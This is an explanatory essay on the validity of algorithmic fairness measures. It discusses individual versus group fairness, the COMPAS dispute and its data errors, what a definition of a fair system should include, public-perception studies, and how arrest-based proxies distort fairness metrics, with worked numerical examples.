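Jacobs and Wallach go further and claim that the best-known debates over fairness formulas are really debates about values that researchers have conducted in mathematical terms. They test this claim on two cases. The older began in 2012, when the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues objected that random hiring can equalize selection rates at the expense of better-qualified individuals. They proposed that people who are similar with respect to the task should receive similar outcomes. Researchers call this requirement individual fairness and the parity criteria group fairness.

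In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) describes an employer whose software recommends men for interviews more often than women. The employer adjusts the software to correct this. A man who doesn't get an interview then complains that the employer invited women with very similar qualifications.

Suppose the software scores a work test, and the employer adjusts for equal selection rates by inviting men who score at least 70 and women who score at least 60. A woman who scores 65 is then invited, but a man with the same score is not. If "similar" means having the same score, this adjustment achieves group fairness but violates individual fairness.

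Jacobs and Wallach treat individual fairness and group fairness as conflicting understandings of fairness. Group fairness does not account for harm to particular people, so a measure of it will always lack content validity as a measure of individual fairness. Choosing between them requires a value judgment about how much individual experiences should matter.

Binns comes close to the opposite conclusion. He argues that individual and group fairness measures can express the same moral concern, and that they seem to conflict because people don't state their assumptions about the purpose of the decision and the source of the unfairness. In measurement terms, he is suggesting that individual and group fairness may be two operationalizations of one concept.

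The work test shows how this could happen. Suppose the employer learns that the test understates women's ability by ten points, perhaps because its examples come from jobs that few women have held. The woman's 65 is then equivalent to a man's 75. Once the employer corrects the scores, everyone with 70 or more gets an interview, whatever their gender, and people with equal scores get equal treatment. The conflict disappears because the man's complaint rested on a faulty measurement, and the employer hasn't had to decide how much individuals matter.

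But the employer might add the same ten points for a different reason. The test may measure present skill accurately, and the employer may think that a woman who scored 65 despite less access to training has achieved as much as a man who scored 75. This is a moral judgment about which people count as similar. *The Fairness Field Guide* quotes a later passage in which Binns recommends building egalitarian concerns into the definition of similarity this way. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports Fleisher's related objection that individual fairness is circular as a definition of fairness, because deciding which features make people similar already requires moral judgments about what is fair.

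The two employers use the same cutoffs and invite the same people, but one has corrected an error and the other has taken a moral position. So Jacobs and Wallach seem to be wrong that individual and group fairness must be rival understandings. They are right that you can't tell from the formulas whether people are arguing about values, which is a good reason to make both employers explain where the ten points come from.

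### What the two sides of the COMPAS dispute disagreed about

The other case is the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to the score's unequal error rates, and Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that it had predictive parity. Both sides were counting the defendants whom COMPAS labeled high-risk and who did not reoffend within two years, but they divided this number by different totals. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), ProPublica's account of its methods, found that predictions of reoffending were correct 63 percent of the time for Black defendants and 59 percent of the time for white defendants. The first row below gives 100 minus those figures. The second row gives the false positive rates that Barenstein (2019) recalculated in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*.

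| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with a high-risk label, share who did not reoffend | 37% | 41% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a high-risk label | 44.8% | 23.5% |

A judge looking at a high-risk label wants to know how far to trust it. Going by the first row, it deserves roughly the same trust for both groups. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of getting the label anyway, which is in the second row. ProPublica made this point in its answer to Northpointe, saying that judges were the score's main customers and that things look very different to defendants, particularly those the score had wrongly classified.

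Jacobs and Wallach read the two rows as different understandings of group fairness. Predictive parity requires a score to mean the same thing whoever receives it, and error-rate balance requires error rates to be comparable across groups. Their reading holds on the central question, because even with perfect data, both sides would still face the conflict that Chouldechova proved and could not decide which criterion to give up by measuring anything further.

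Even if both sides had agreed on one definition of fairness from the start, they would still have had a fair amount to dispute, beginning with the data. ProPublica had arrest records up to the end of March 2016, so it could follow defendants for a full two years only if they had received their scores by about April 1, 2014. Barenstein found that ProPublica correctly dropped people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but kept 998 who had. This raised the apparent rate of reoffending from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent.

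The mistake matters under only one of the two definitions. All 998 defendants had reoffended, so they don't enter the false positive rate, and ProPublica's main finding is unchanged. But precision in the corrected data falls from 63 to 55 percent for Black defendants and from 59 to 49 percent for white defendants, which widens the gap from four percentage points to six. Northpointe had used the same data for its defense and missed the error. Even someone who shares Northpointe's understanding of fairness would have to ask whether a six-point gap is small enough to call parity.

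People who agreed on error-rate balance would still have to decide what counts as an error. COMPAS sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk, and ProPublica counted medium as high. The same people might also question whether a new arrest is good evidence of a new crime, which is how COMPAS treats it.

Mulligan and colleagues describe a disagreement that is harder to classify, in which the parties might agree on the purpose of fairness, such as treating defendants with dignity or giving people what they deserve, but disagree about which thing has to be fair. Northpointe and ProPublica both examined the score, which is only one part of a court's procedure. Mulligan and colleagues cite the ethnographer Angèle Christin, who found probation officers changing the information they entered until COMPAS-like tools gave the result they considered right. A score with perfectly balanced errors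 would not guarantee much about the fairness of such a court. The parties could therefore share their values and still need a definition that specifies whether it covers the software or the whole process.

A more cynical explanation is that the two sides were defending their interests. Northpointe sold the score, and *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* cites evidence that people's views of what is fair depend heavily on whether the outcome favors them. Gallie thought this explanation was sometimes correct for endless disputes in general, but not always, because respectable arguments can sustain a dispute that no argument can settle. That seems true here. A judge who can't tell what a score means will use it badly, which is a reason to want predictive parity regardless of who profits from it.

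Jacobs and Wallach's thesis is therefore right about the core of the COMPAS dispute, but for the rest of it they separate arguments about values too sharply from arguments about measurement, even though they acknowledge that values also enter into measurement. For example, whether a six-point gap is close enough to equal depends partly on sampling error and partly on how much inequality a court should accept.

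### Defining the problem away

If a measure only has to match the definition its makers have stated, they can secure content validity by choosing a convenient definition, because a definition that contains less is easier to capture in full. Suppose a company defines a fair risk score as one with equal precision across groups, and then measures precision. The measure covers the whole definition and nothing else. The company could even define a fair score as one that applies the same formula to everyone. Nearly all software would pass that test, and by this standard the test would have excellent content validity.

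Adcock and Collier argue that the background concept offers a limited and fairly stable set of meanings at any given time, and that a researcher who goes outside it risks being dismissed or misunderstood. For example, people would not accept a definition of fairness as speed. Adcock and Collier also ask researchers to go beyond a one-sentence definition and set out the parts of the concept and its relation to neighboring concepts. Researchers should defend their choice with reasons that fit the purpose of the research, without pretending that the background concept rules out every alternative.

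This rules out absurd definitions but not convenient ones. The limit is loosest for words with dozens of accepted meanings, which are the words people are most tempted to redefine. Equal precision and applying one rule to everyone both fall well within the accepted meanings of fairness, and the second is among the oldest. The penalty for using a word oddly is also weak. Scholars may dismiss a colleague who does it, but a company may be happy for its customers to understand "fair" more generously than the company means it.

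Awkward cases can also show what a narrow definition leaves out. Scholars of democracy amended theirs because elected governments that could not overrule their own armies rated highly under it. Similarly, someone who defines fair hiring as equal selection rates has to decide whether it is fair for an employer to equalize the rates by hiring from one group at random. A defender of the definition can say yes, but has to do so openly. Sireci and Faulkner-Bond's panels of independent people would also help by looking for what the definition has missed. If a test can't cover everything, the definition may list the parts that the test leaves unmeasured. A company could hardly object to adding that list to a claim of fairness.

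Jacobs argues that measurement is a form of governance because the assumptions built into a measure are decisions that reflect values and affect people, even if nobody presents them as decisions. Some of these decisions concern what happens inside a system. For example, requiring people to choose one of two genders to open an account on a website is a rule about who may take part. Other decisions concern the system as a whole, such as when its makers may declare it fair.

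On this view, a company that picks a narrow definition of fairness also affects people outside the company. People who hear that a system is fair may expect equal treatment, justice, or dignity, and Jacobs warns that calling unequal outcomes fair can make inequality worse. A county might buy a risk score certified as fair and then see no need to hear complaints about it. Defendants would then be harmed by a definition they had no part in choosing. Jacobs and Wallach add that mathematical language makes such a choice harder for them to notice, let alone dispute.

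Unlike Adcock and Collier's limits, Jacobs's argument explains why the choice needs a public justification. But it provides no way to tell a good definition from a bad one, and it doesn't establish who should make the final decision. It also relies mostly on consequential validity, the separate question of how using a measure affects people. The company that measured equal precision could accept everything Jacobs says about harm and still correctly claim that its measure matches its definition.

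So neither reply shows that a narrow definition lowers content validity, and probably no reply could as long as the stated definition is the standard. But the company has not justified using the broader word "fairness". If it reported that its score was equally precise for both groups, the claim would be accurate and few people would mistake it for a promise of justice. When it calls the same result fairness, its customers will judge the claim by their own understanding of the word, and the measure may leave out most of what matters by that standard.

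## Substance: what a definition of a fair system has to include

If the company wants to keep the word "fairness" and define it in a way its customers would recognize, it has to choose the definition's components. Under Jacobs and Wallach's test of substantive validity, it can go wrong by leaving out part of fairness or by including something that isn't part of it.

The table below lists the main candidates, each as a question that a rejected applicant from group B might ask the employer in the hiring example. In that example, the system selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A, of whom 40 were qualified, and 30 of 100 from group B, of whom 24 were qualified. The last column shows whether the eight counts behind all four parity criteria are enough to answer the question.

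| Component | The applicant's question | Do the eight counts answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of outcomes | Did my group get fewer of the jobs? | yes |
| Distribution of errors | Did you turn away qualified people from my group more often? | yes, if the records of who is qualified are right |
| Decision procedure | Did you judge me on relevant information, by the same rules as everyone else? | no |
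| Respectful treatment | Did you treat me as someone who matters as much as the others? | no |
| Explanation | Why did you reject me, and what would have changed your mind? | no |
| Chance to contest | If you made a mistake, how can I get you to correct it? | no |
| Repair of past injustice | Why did so few of us qualify, and what will you do about it? | no, though they show the gap of 50 to 30 |

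Passing all four tests would still leave the last five questions open, and more criteria based on the same counts would not answer them.

### Outcomes and errors

People who care about outcomes want to know who gets the jobs. Suppose group B had contained only 5 qualified applicants, and the system had selected 4 of them and one unqualified person. Its true positive rate and precision for group B would still be 0.80, the same as for group A, so it would still pass both tests. But group A would have 50 jobs and group B would have 5, a difference that a definition without outcomes would leave out.

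Errors matter because each one wrongs a particular person, which was ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS. If a definition covered only outcomes, a careless employer who filled group B's share of the jobs at random would count as fair. Outcomes and errors are both clearly part of what people mean by fairness, and people mostly disagree about what else a definition should include.

### How the employer treats people

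Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, cite studies of human decisions in which people with a strong influence over the process were more likely to see a bad outcome as fair. Psychologists have used such work to draw up criteria for a fair procedure. The people affected should have a voice and some influence over the result. The procedure should be consistent, unbiased, based on accurate information, open to correction and ethical. An employer who feeds postcodes into a formula is perfectly consistent, because the formula treats every postcode alike, but does badly on most of the other criteria.

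Respect is harder to define. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman proposes that discrimination is wrong if and only if it demeans someone, meaning that it denies their equal moral worth. An employer could demean group B without changing any of the eight counts, for example by sending group A a polite rejection and telling group B that people from their area never do well. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* objects to Hellman's proposal with the example of an imaginary society whose religion reveres women but allows them only two roles, homemaker and sacred temple prostitute. These rules don't demean women, yet they harm them and seem wrongly discriminatory. The example shows that respect can't be all that fairness requires, but it could still be part of it.

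Explanation is a less obvious part of the definition, since it could be seen as only a way to find out whether a decision was fair. The argument for including it is that an employer owes reasons to the people it turns away, so refusing to give reasons is unfair in itself. Explanations also matter for appeals, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing its basis. Yurrita and colleagues point out that European data protection law explicitly gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions but does not explicitly give them a right to an explanation.

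The chance to contest a decision matters most when a score is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach report that many American school districts used software scores to help decide whether teachers kept their jobs, often without letting teachers challenge the scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

Parity criteria can fail to reflect the benefit of appeals. The hiring system rejects 16 qualified people, 10 in group A and 6 in group B. Suppose the employer introduces appeals and half of the people in each group win jobs that way. The true positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 in both groups, and precision rises from 0.80 to about 0.82 in both. False positive rates do not change, and group B's selection rate is still 60 percent of group A's. Eight more qualified people have jobs, but the system passes and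 fails the same tests as before, two of each, because each test only compares the groups.

### Repair of past injustice

Some researchers want algorithms to favor groups that institutions have treated unjustly. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their argument that where society is unjust to a group, an algorithm that treats everyone alike passes the injustice on and makes it harder to see. Proposals include lowering the risk scores of groups that the police have watched too closely, and designing lending programs to make up for discriminatory housing policy.

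In the hiring example, 50 people in group A are qualified and 30 in group B. If this is because group B had worse schools, the harm occurred before anyone applied, and a perfectly accurate system would continue it by hiring 50 people from A and 30 from B. Under a definition that doesn't include repairing past harm, the gap of 20 would count as a fact about the applicants.

Some people reject repair outright because they think favoring group B would be another case of discrimination. Others accept that someone owes group B a remedy but think the government owes it, since the employer didn't run the schools. On this second view, repair is a matter of justice, and a hiring system can be fair without it.

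### Equal opportunity and the omission of justice

Jacobs and Wallach argue that parity criteria omit justice. Many understandings of fairness depend on some notion of justice, such as procedural justice (how people reach decisions) or distributive justice (who gets what). A measure that leaves justice out entirely can't fully capture any of these understandings and is unlikely to do much about historical wrongs.

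Jacobs and Wallach use equal opportunity as an example. Arneson (2018), in *Four Conceptions of Equal Opportunity*, distinguishes four non-equivalent interpretations of the ideal and finds all of them contestable. Jacobs and Wallach think parity criteria might express one or two of the four at most, even though Hardt and colleagues named one of these criteria "equal opportunity".

The encyclopedia's current entry on *Equality of Opportunity* arranges conceptions of equal opportunity on a spectrum from formal to substantive, by how many kinds of obstacle each one counts. Three well-known positions on that spectrum show where the formulas fit and where they don't.

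Under formal equality of opportunity, anyone may apply and the best-qualified applicant gets the job. Equal true positive rates roughly fit this view, because the criterion is based on people's present qualifications, regardless of how they got them.

The philosopher John Rawls asked for more. Under what he called fair equality of opportunity, people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever family they were born into. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) puts a version of this into mathematics. Let *e* be a person's effort, *c* and *c′* two sets of circumstances such as a rich or a poor family, and *F* the distribution of the benefit *u* that people receive. Then for every level of effort and every pair of circumstances,

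$$F(u \mid c, e) = F(u \mid c', e).$$

People who make the same effort should face the same spread of results. An employer can't check this from its files, which record qualifications but not effort or native talent.

Researchers have therefore used equal selection rates as a substitute. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) lists this criterion among those that express Rawls's idea, and *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) concludes that the richer notion of equal opportunity is closer to equal selection rates, possibly with conditions, than to the measure called "equal opportunity". According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), this substitution assumes that talent and motivation are equally common in every group. If they are, and opportunities are equal, selection rates should be equal too.

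But the inference doesn't work in reverse. An employer can equalize selection rates with a quota or a lottery without changing the schools. *The Fairness Field Guide* adds that by the time a system makes its decision, it is normally too late to give people the chance to develop qualifications. No hiring system could achieve Rawls's version, which, according to *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), would take massive redistribution to offset the advantages that people get from their families.

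Luck egalitarians go further than Rawls and hold that unchosen luck of any kind, from having rich parents to being struck by lightning, should not affect who wins a fair competition. Since nobody can separate luck from choice in each applicant's record, the economist John Roemer proposed controlling for a few known matters of luck, such as race, gender and disability. In the hiring example, the employer might rank each group separately and take the top 40 from each. This again produces equal selection rates, but with selection on merit within each group.

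Jacobs and Wallach's estimate of one or two conceptions looks about right, if perhaps a little generous, because the formulas capture signs of equal opportunity that an employer can also produce by other means. Their broader claim about justice needs a qualification, because equal selection rates are a rule about who gets what. The criterion therefore covers one small part of distributive justice, the shares that two groups receive in a single decision. If someone claims to have measured only that part, leaving out the rest is not a failure of measurement.

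Arneson also suggests that equal opportunity is never morally desirable in itself and is at best a means to justice in some circumstances. If that is right, even people with a perfect measure of equal opportunity would still have to check whether it had led to justice.

### A much wider definition and a narrow one

Some scholars would extend the definition far beyond the system. They call their approach substantive fairness, which is unrelated to substantive validity, and contrast it with formal approaches that cover only the moment of decision.

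Their main case is pretrial detention in the United States, with a hypothetical risk score that never makes a mistake. They argue that past and present discrimination has exposed Black Americans to more of the conditions that lead to crime. The score would therefore label a larger share of Black defendants high-risk, and judges would detain more of them. Like a perfect hiring system, the score would pass every parity test except equal selection rates, but the court would in effect be punishing people for having suffered an injustice.

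Before a decision is made, governments can reduce the differences between people that feed into it, for example through better schools and affordable housing. Afterward, they can reduce how much depends on the outcome. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin argues that in societies that send people through a few all-or-nothing competitions, such as admission to a good college, fights over who deserves a place would matter less if there were more ways to a comfortable life. Similarly, several American jurisdictions have stopped seeking to detain people accused of misdemeanors and non-violent felonies before trial, and have not seen reoffending rise.

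This approach also makes the conflict that Chouldechova proved between precision and error rates less important. The conflict is serious because a high-risk label can put someone in jail. If the label led to help with housing or treatment, people would have less reason to object to unequal false positive rates.

This seems convincing as a criticism of courts, but it has an awkward result as a definition of a fair system. The employer's hiring system would count as unfair until the schools improved, whatever the employer did, and so would a careless competitor's. The approach is more useful for deciding whether to build a system, or what to do instead, than for telling a better system from a worse one. Its supporters accept that it offers no precise checklist and that people will dispute the answers to its questions.

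Narrow definitions are good for this kind of comparison. Jacobs and Wallach note that parity criteria appeal to computer scientists because they are quantitative and stay within a single system. Two auditors with the same eight counts will also compute the same four rates. A regulator can set a threshold, such as the 80 percent figure for selection rates, and show that an employer has fallen below it. A buyer can compare two products. ProPublica could make its case against COMPAS partly because anyone with the data could recount the false positives, whereas the company could have more easily dismissed a complaint that courts treated defendants without respect.

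A narrow definition also holds employers responsible only for what they control, which includes whom they reject but not how the state funds schools. But the boundary that makes parity criteria convenient also excludes explanation and appeals, which employers do control. The argument from responsibility therefore supports leaving out most of repair, but not explanation and appeals.

### What people themselves include

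Specialists might overlook something that everyone else considers part of fairness. In July 2021 the German Internet Panel, which surveys a representative sample of people aged 16 to 75, described to respondents computer programs that helped make decisions about loans, prisoners, job applicants and the unemployed. Respondents rated how fair each way of deciding was and explained their first rating in their own words. The researchers deliberately gave them no definition of fairness.

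Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, read 3,697 of these explanations and could interpret 3,404. They developed 23 codes from the answers and assigned up to five to each answer, making 4,366 assignments in total.

| Theme | Share of codes | Most frequent code in the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Human elements in decisions | 43% | every person is unique, so comparison with others is wrong (745) |
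| Shortcomings of the data | 25% | data capture only a small part of a life (600) |
| Social impact | 16% | violation of privacy (222) |
| Properties of AI | 16% | useful as an assistant if humans keep control (404) |

Respondents most often complained that it was unfair to judge one person by how similar people had behaved, as every statistical prediction does. This complaint doesn't fit neatly under any of the seven components. If fairness rules out such judgments, no system that relies on statistical prediction can be fully fair. Another 388 codes recorded a wish for a personal conversation.

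Respondents rarely mentioned the subjects that dominate the technical literature. Unequal access to resources came up 134 times, lack of transparency 25 times and historical bias 11 times. These counts measure what came to mind, so they don't show that Germans consider bias irrelevant. The sample description that Szafran and Bach print mentions no demographic groups or error rates, so respondents had little to prompt them to think of bias.

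Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment in which they told 267 people about Kim, whose application for a bank loan had been unsuccessful. The story had 24 versions, which differed in whether Kim got an explanation, whether the loan was for a house or a holiday, and whether the system decided alone or a bank employee checked the cases in which it had low confidence. Depending on the version, Kim had no appeal, could object and send more information, or could ask a human to make a new decision.

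Explanations raised people's ratings of how fairly the bank had informed Kim, and either kind of appeal raised their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found moderate evidence that human oversight had no effect. Both ratings predicted how fair people found the process overall, but the procedure rating was the stronger predictor.

One of the seven items in the questionnaire on procedure was about whether Kim could get the decision corrected, so the result for appeals is partly built into the measure. Appeals had by far their largest effect on that item. They also raised the average rating of whether Kim had a voice from −1.84 to −0.81 or −0.65, on a scale from −3 to 3. That is independent evidence, but the average was still below zero.

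The German respondents often wanted a person to make the decision, whereas the bank employee in the experiment only checked doubtful cases. This may explain why the German answers and the experiment seem to conflict on human involvement. When Yurrita and colleagues asked for comments, 75 of the 267 participants wanted more human involvement, whether or not their version already included the employee.

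Lima and colleagues tested repair, the component most open to dispute. They showed 1,193 Americans an algorithm that helped with hiring (598 people) or bail decisions (595 people). In one version it favored historically marginalized people over others with similar records, and in another it favored historically privileged people. In a third it treated everyone equally, and in a fourth the researchers didn't say how it treated different groups. They called the third version "fair", though it was fair only in the sense that it ignored group membership.

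Participants of all political views rated the equal-treatment version well and the version that favored the privileged badly. They disagreed about the version that favored the marginalized. In hiring, more liberal participants trusted and supported this version more. The study does not report the same trend for fairness ratings, so some liberals may have supported the algorithm for reasons other than thinking it fair. For bail, participants who did not identify as white rated this version fairer than white participants did. Telling people about past discrimination beforehand made no detectable difference to their ratings.

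Such studies are good evidence about the background concept, since it consists of what people mean by "fairness". When hundreds of people call a decision unfair because nobody spoke to the person affected, a definition without personal contact leaves out part of what they mean. But a developer still has to choose from that range of meanings, and a vote would be a poor way to choose. About two-thirds of Lima and colleagues' participants were white, so a majority decision on bail would largely reflect the views of people whom the disputed algorithm was least likely to help. A vote would also reflect people's tendency to call a process fair when it favors them.

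A single applicant also can't observe a false positive rate, so may be content with a system that treats the applicant's whole group badly. A well-written explanation can improve ratings without improving anything else, such as the outcome for Kim, who lost the loan in all 24 versions.

### Whether accuracy belongs

People may also count things as part of fairness that don't belong there. In the loan experiment, many participants said that a quick decision made the process fair. Speed is useful to applicants, but a quick decision can still be unfair. Accuracy is harder to exclude from the definition, because a fair system that is usually wrong sounds like a contradiction.

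Suppose the employer replaces its system with a lottery that gives all 200 applicants the same chance at the same 80 jobs. On average, the results would be as follows, with group A first:

| | Hiring system | Lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 and 0.086 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.50 and 0.30 |
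| Correct decisions | 168 of 200 | 104 of 200 |

The lottery passes three of the four tests and the hiring system passes two, even though the lottery hires half as many qualified people. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to include accuracy in the definition. The earlier encyclopedia entry supports this view, holding that a lottery violates formal equality of opportunity unless the applicants are equally qualified or the employer has no feasible way to tell them apart. Someone who thinks that nobody has a special claim to a job can reply that the lottery is wasteful but perfectly fair.

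"Accuracy" can mean that a system is usually right or that it uses correct and suitable information about the person. Psychologists mean the second when they list accuracy among the criteria of a fair procedure. An employer that rejects someone because of another person's criminal record has treated that applicant unfairly, even if its system is right 99 percent of the time. The German respondents cared about this too. They mentioned incomplete, distorted or outdated data 1,077 times, and the general point that algorithms make mistakes only 40 times.

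Overall accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, which is 84 percent for the hiring system. The employer could raise it to 92 percent by rejecting the 16 unqualified people the system now selects. This would benefit the employer, but it wouldn't help any of the qualified people the system rejects.

There is also a practical reason to keep overall accuracy out of the definition. People often want to know how much accuracy a system would lose if it were made fairer, and they could not ask this clearly if accuracy were part of fairness. The same problem arises when equality is part of the definition of democracy. A developer could also report that a system had become fairer because its errors had fallen, even though the gap between groups had grown. So correct information about each person seems to belong to fairness, while the overall rate of correct decisions is better treated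 as a separate virtue.

### Completeness and usability

A definition with all seven components would leave out little, but applying it would be slow and expensive. An auditor would have to interview applicants, read rejection letters, follow appeals and find out why group B had fewer qualified members. Two careful auditors might still disagree about whether the letters were respectful, and their verdicts on two employers would be hard to compare.

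Adcock and Collier advise checking whether an addition to a democracy index changes the scores, and the same check helps in defining a fair system. Adding appeals to the definition will not affect a buyer's comparison of products that all come with the same appeals process, but it will affect a comparison between an employer that hears appeals and one that refuses to.

Some of the components that parity criteria omit are fairly easy to count. An employer could report what share of rejected applicants in each group received specific reasons, how many appealed and how many won. Suppose 5 of the 10 qualified people rejected from group A win their appeals, but only 1 of the 6 from group B does. The true positive rates, which were equal before the appeals, are then 0.90 and about 0.83. These figures have limits, because a form letter can count as an explanation, and participants in the loan experiment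 felt that Kim had little voice even when there was an appeal.

Respect and repair are much harder to measure. An employer might reasonably define fair hiring by outcomes, errors, reasons and appeals, and state that it has not assessed the other components. Adding respect without a way to check it would make the definition more complete, but would also let the employer claim something it had never measured.

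## Constructs inside fairness measures: outcomes, similarity and group membership

Outcomes and errors are much easier to count than respect, but the counts depend on other measurements. To compute a true positive rate, an auditor has to know who is qualified and who belongs to group B. "Qualified" and "group B" are both constructs that someone has to define and operationalize first. If they do this badly, the formula will give a wrong answer, as it did for the employer whose records missed ten qualified people in group B.

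Eckhouse, Lum and colleagues (2018), in *Layers of Bias*, describe this dependence in courts' risk scores. Their top layer contains the statistical tests of fairness and the trade-offs between them. The middle layer contains the data, which come from a racially biased criminal justice system and can distort both the scores and the outcomes used to check them. The bottom layer concerns whether courts may fairly judge individuals on the basis of groups, a practice that was also the most frequent complaint in the German survey. Eckhouse and colleagues argue that each layer depends on the ones below it, so without assurances about the foundations "the fairness of the top layers is irrelevant." Jacobs and Wallach see a similar pattern in definitions of fairness, many of which contain contested constructs such as similarity, quality, race and gender.

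"Irrelevant" is probably too strong. A fault in the data can invalidate one fairness test without affecting another, and which one depends on the fault.

### Arrests in place of crimes

COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests, so the proxy omits part of the construct and includes something outside it. These errors may also differ by race. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report limited evidence that differences in policing matter little for violent crime. For drug offenses, however, surveys suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black Americans at more than twice the rate.

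Suppose two groups, A and B, each have 100 defendants. In each group, 32 people reoffend. A risk score flags 30 people in each group as high-risk, and 24 of them reoffend. Police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters in group B, whether or not the score flagged them, and they arrest nobody else. An auditor has only the arrest records.

| | Truth, either group | Arrest records, group A | Arrest records, group B |
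|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| Precision | 24/30 = 0.80 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| True positive rate | 24/32 = 0.75 | 12/16 = 0.75 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| False positive rate | 6/68 ≈ 0.09 | 18/84 ≈ 0.21 | 12/76 ≈ 0.16 |

The auditor will correctly find that the score satisfies equal opportunity, but will also find a 20-percentage-point gap in predictive parity that is an artifact of policing. It would be wrong for the auditor to then advise judges to trust a high-risk label less for group A, because 80 percent of high-risk labels are correct in each group. The false positive rates also look unequal, because the auditor counts flagged reoffenders whom police never caught as false positives.

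To see why the true positive rate survives, write *c* for the share of reoffenders whom police arrest, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.75 in group B. The auditor's two figures are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{24c}{30}, \qquad \text{true positive rate} = \frac{24c}{32c} = \frac{24}{32}.$$

Missed arrests reduce the numerator of precision but not the denominator, because the score flagged 30 people regardless of what police did later. The numerator and denominator of the true positive rate both count reoffenders, so *c* cancels.

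The share of reoffenders who are arrested cancels out of the measured true positive rate only if it is the same for flagged and unflagged reoffenders. But police may watch flagged people more closely. Suppose police in group B still arrest 24 reoffenders, but 21 of them are flagged and only 3 are not. The measured true positive rate rises to 21/24, or 0.875, so the score seems to detect reoffenders better in group B than in group A, although it detects the same number. False arrests also prevent this cancellation. If police in group B made the original 24 arrests, 18 of them of flagged people, and also arrested six unflagged people who had done nothing, the measured rate would be 18/30, or 0.60.

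According to Fogliato and colleagues, when there are no false arrests, the measured rate is correct if and only if reoffenders whom police miss have the same odds of having been flagged as those whom police arrest. In the original example, the odds are 3 to 1 for both kinds of reoffender in both groups. When police watch flagged people in group B more closely, the odds are 21 to 3 for the reoffenders they arrest and 3 to 5 for those they miss. The researchers think a score is unlikely in practice to flag missed reoffenders more readily than arrested ones. If they are right, arrest records will tend to make a score look better at finding reoffenders than it is.

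Detention causes a different problem, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended. Suppose judges in group B detain 15 of the 30 flagged people, including 12 of the 24 who would have reoffended, and the auditor leaves the detained people out. If police arrest three quarters of the remaining reoffenders, the auditor sees 9 arrests among the 15 flagged people still free and 6 among the unflagged. Measured precision is still 0.60, but the measured true positive rate falls from 0.75 to 0.60. Missed arrests had distorted precision but not the true positive rate, so the two problems affect different criteria. Selection rates, which don't use the outcome, are 0.30 in both groups throughout.

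Missing outcomes also distort comparisons outside the courts. In consumer lending, lenders learn who repays only if they approve the loan. Coston, Holstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, cite a finding that gaps between groups were notably smaller among approved borrowers than among all applicants. They also cite a study of New York police stops in which large gaps in error rates remained among the city's residents even when there were none among the people police had stopped.

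### How much the arrest proxy matters for COMPAS

Nobody knows how many reoffenders the COMPAS data miss, so Fogliato and colleagues asked how many missing reoffenders would change the conclusions. They assumed that no arrests were false and that the records were complete for Black defendants but missed some white reoffenders. They call both assumptions implausible and use them mainly to simplify the mathematics.

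In ProPublica's figures, a high-risk label was correct slightly more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. Under these assumptions, the true figure for white defendants rises with every white defendant who was labeled high-risk and reoffended but whose reoffending the data missed. It could then exceed the figure for Black defendants.

The missing reoffenders also affect what people can conclude from Chouldechova's proof, which concerns groups that reoffend at different rates. Fogliato and colleagues considered what would happen if police had missed enough white reoffenders, 12 percent of all white defendants, to make the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. In most of their scenarios, the gaps in COMPAS's precision and error rates were larger than in the arrest data. This is evidence against a conclusion some people drew from the proof, that COMPAS's unequal error rates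 were a harmless by-product of different rearrest rates and would disappear if the two groups reoffended equally often.

Northpointe's defense is also fragile. COMPAS appears well calibrated, meaning that defendants with the same score have about the same rate of rearrest whatever their race. But it would fail a standard statistical test of calibration if just 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8 out of 10, had been missed. If the missed reoffenders were less concentrated at one score, 30 would be enough.

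These are worst cases, and the researchers don't claim that they occurred. Without assumptions about which reoffenders police miss, this kind of analysis can only give wide ranges. For example, a common measure of how well a score ranks people by risk runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking. COMPAS gets about 0.69 for white defendants in the arrest data, but if 12 percent of them reoffended without being arrested, the true value could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. This is good evidence that we can't tell from the arrest data whether COMPAS is fair, but it isn't evidence that COMPAS is less fair than it looks.

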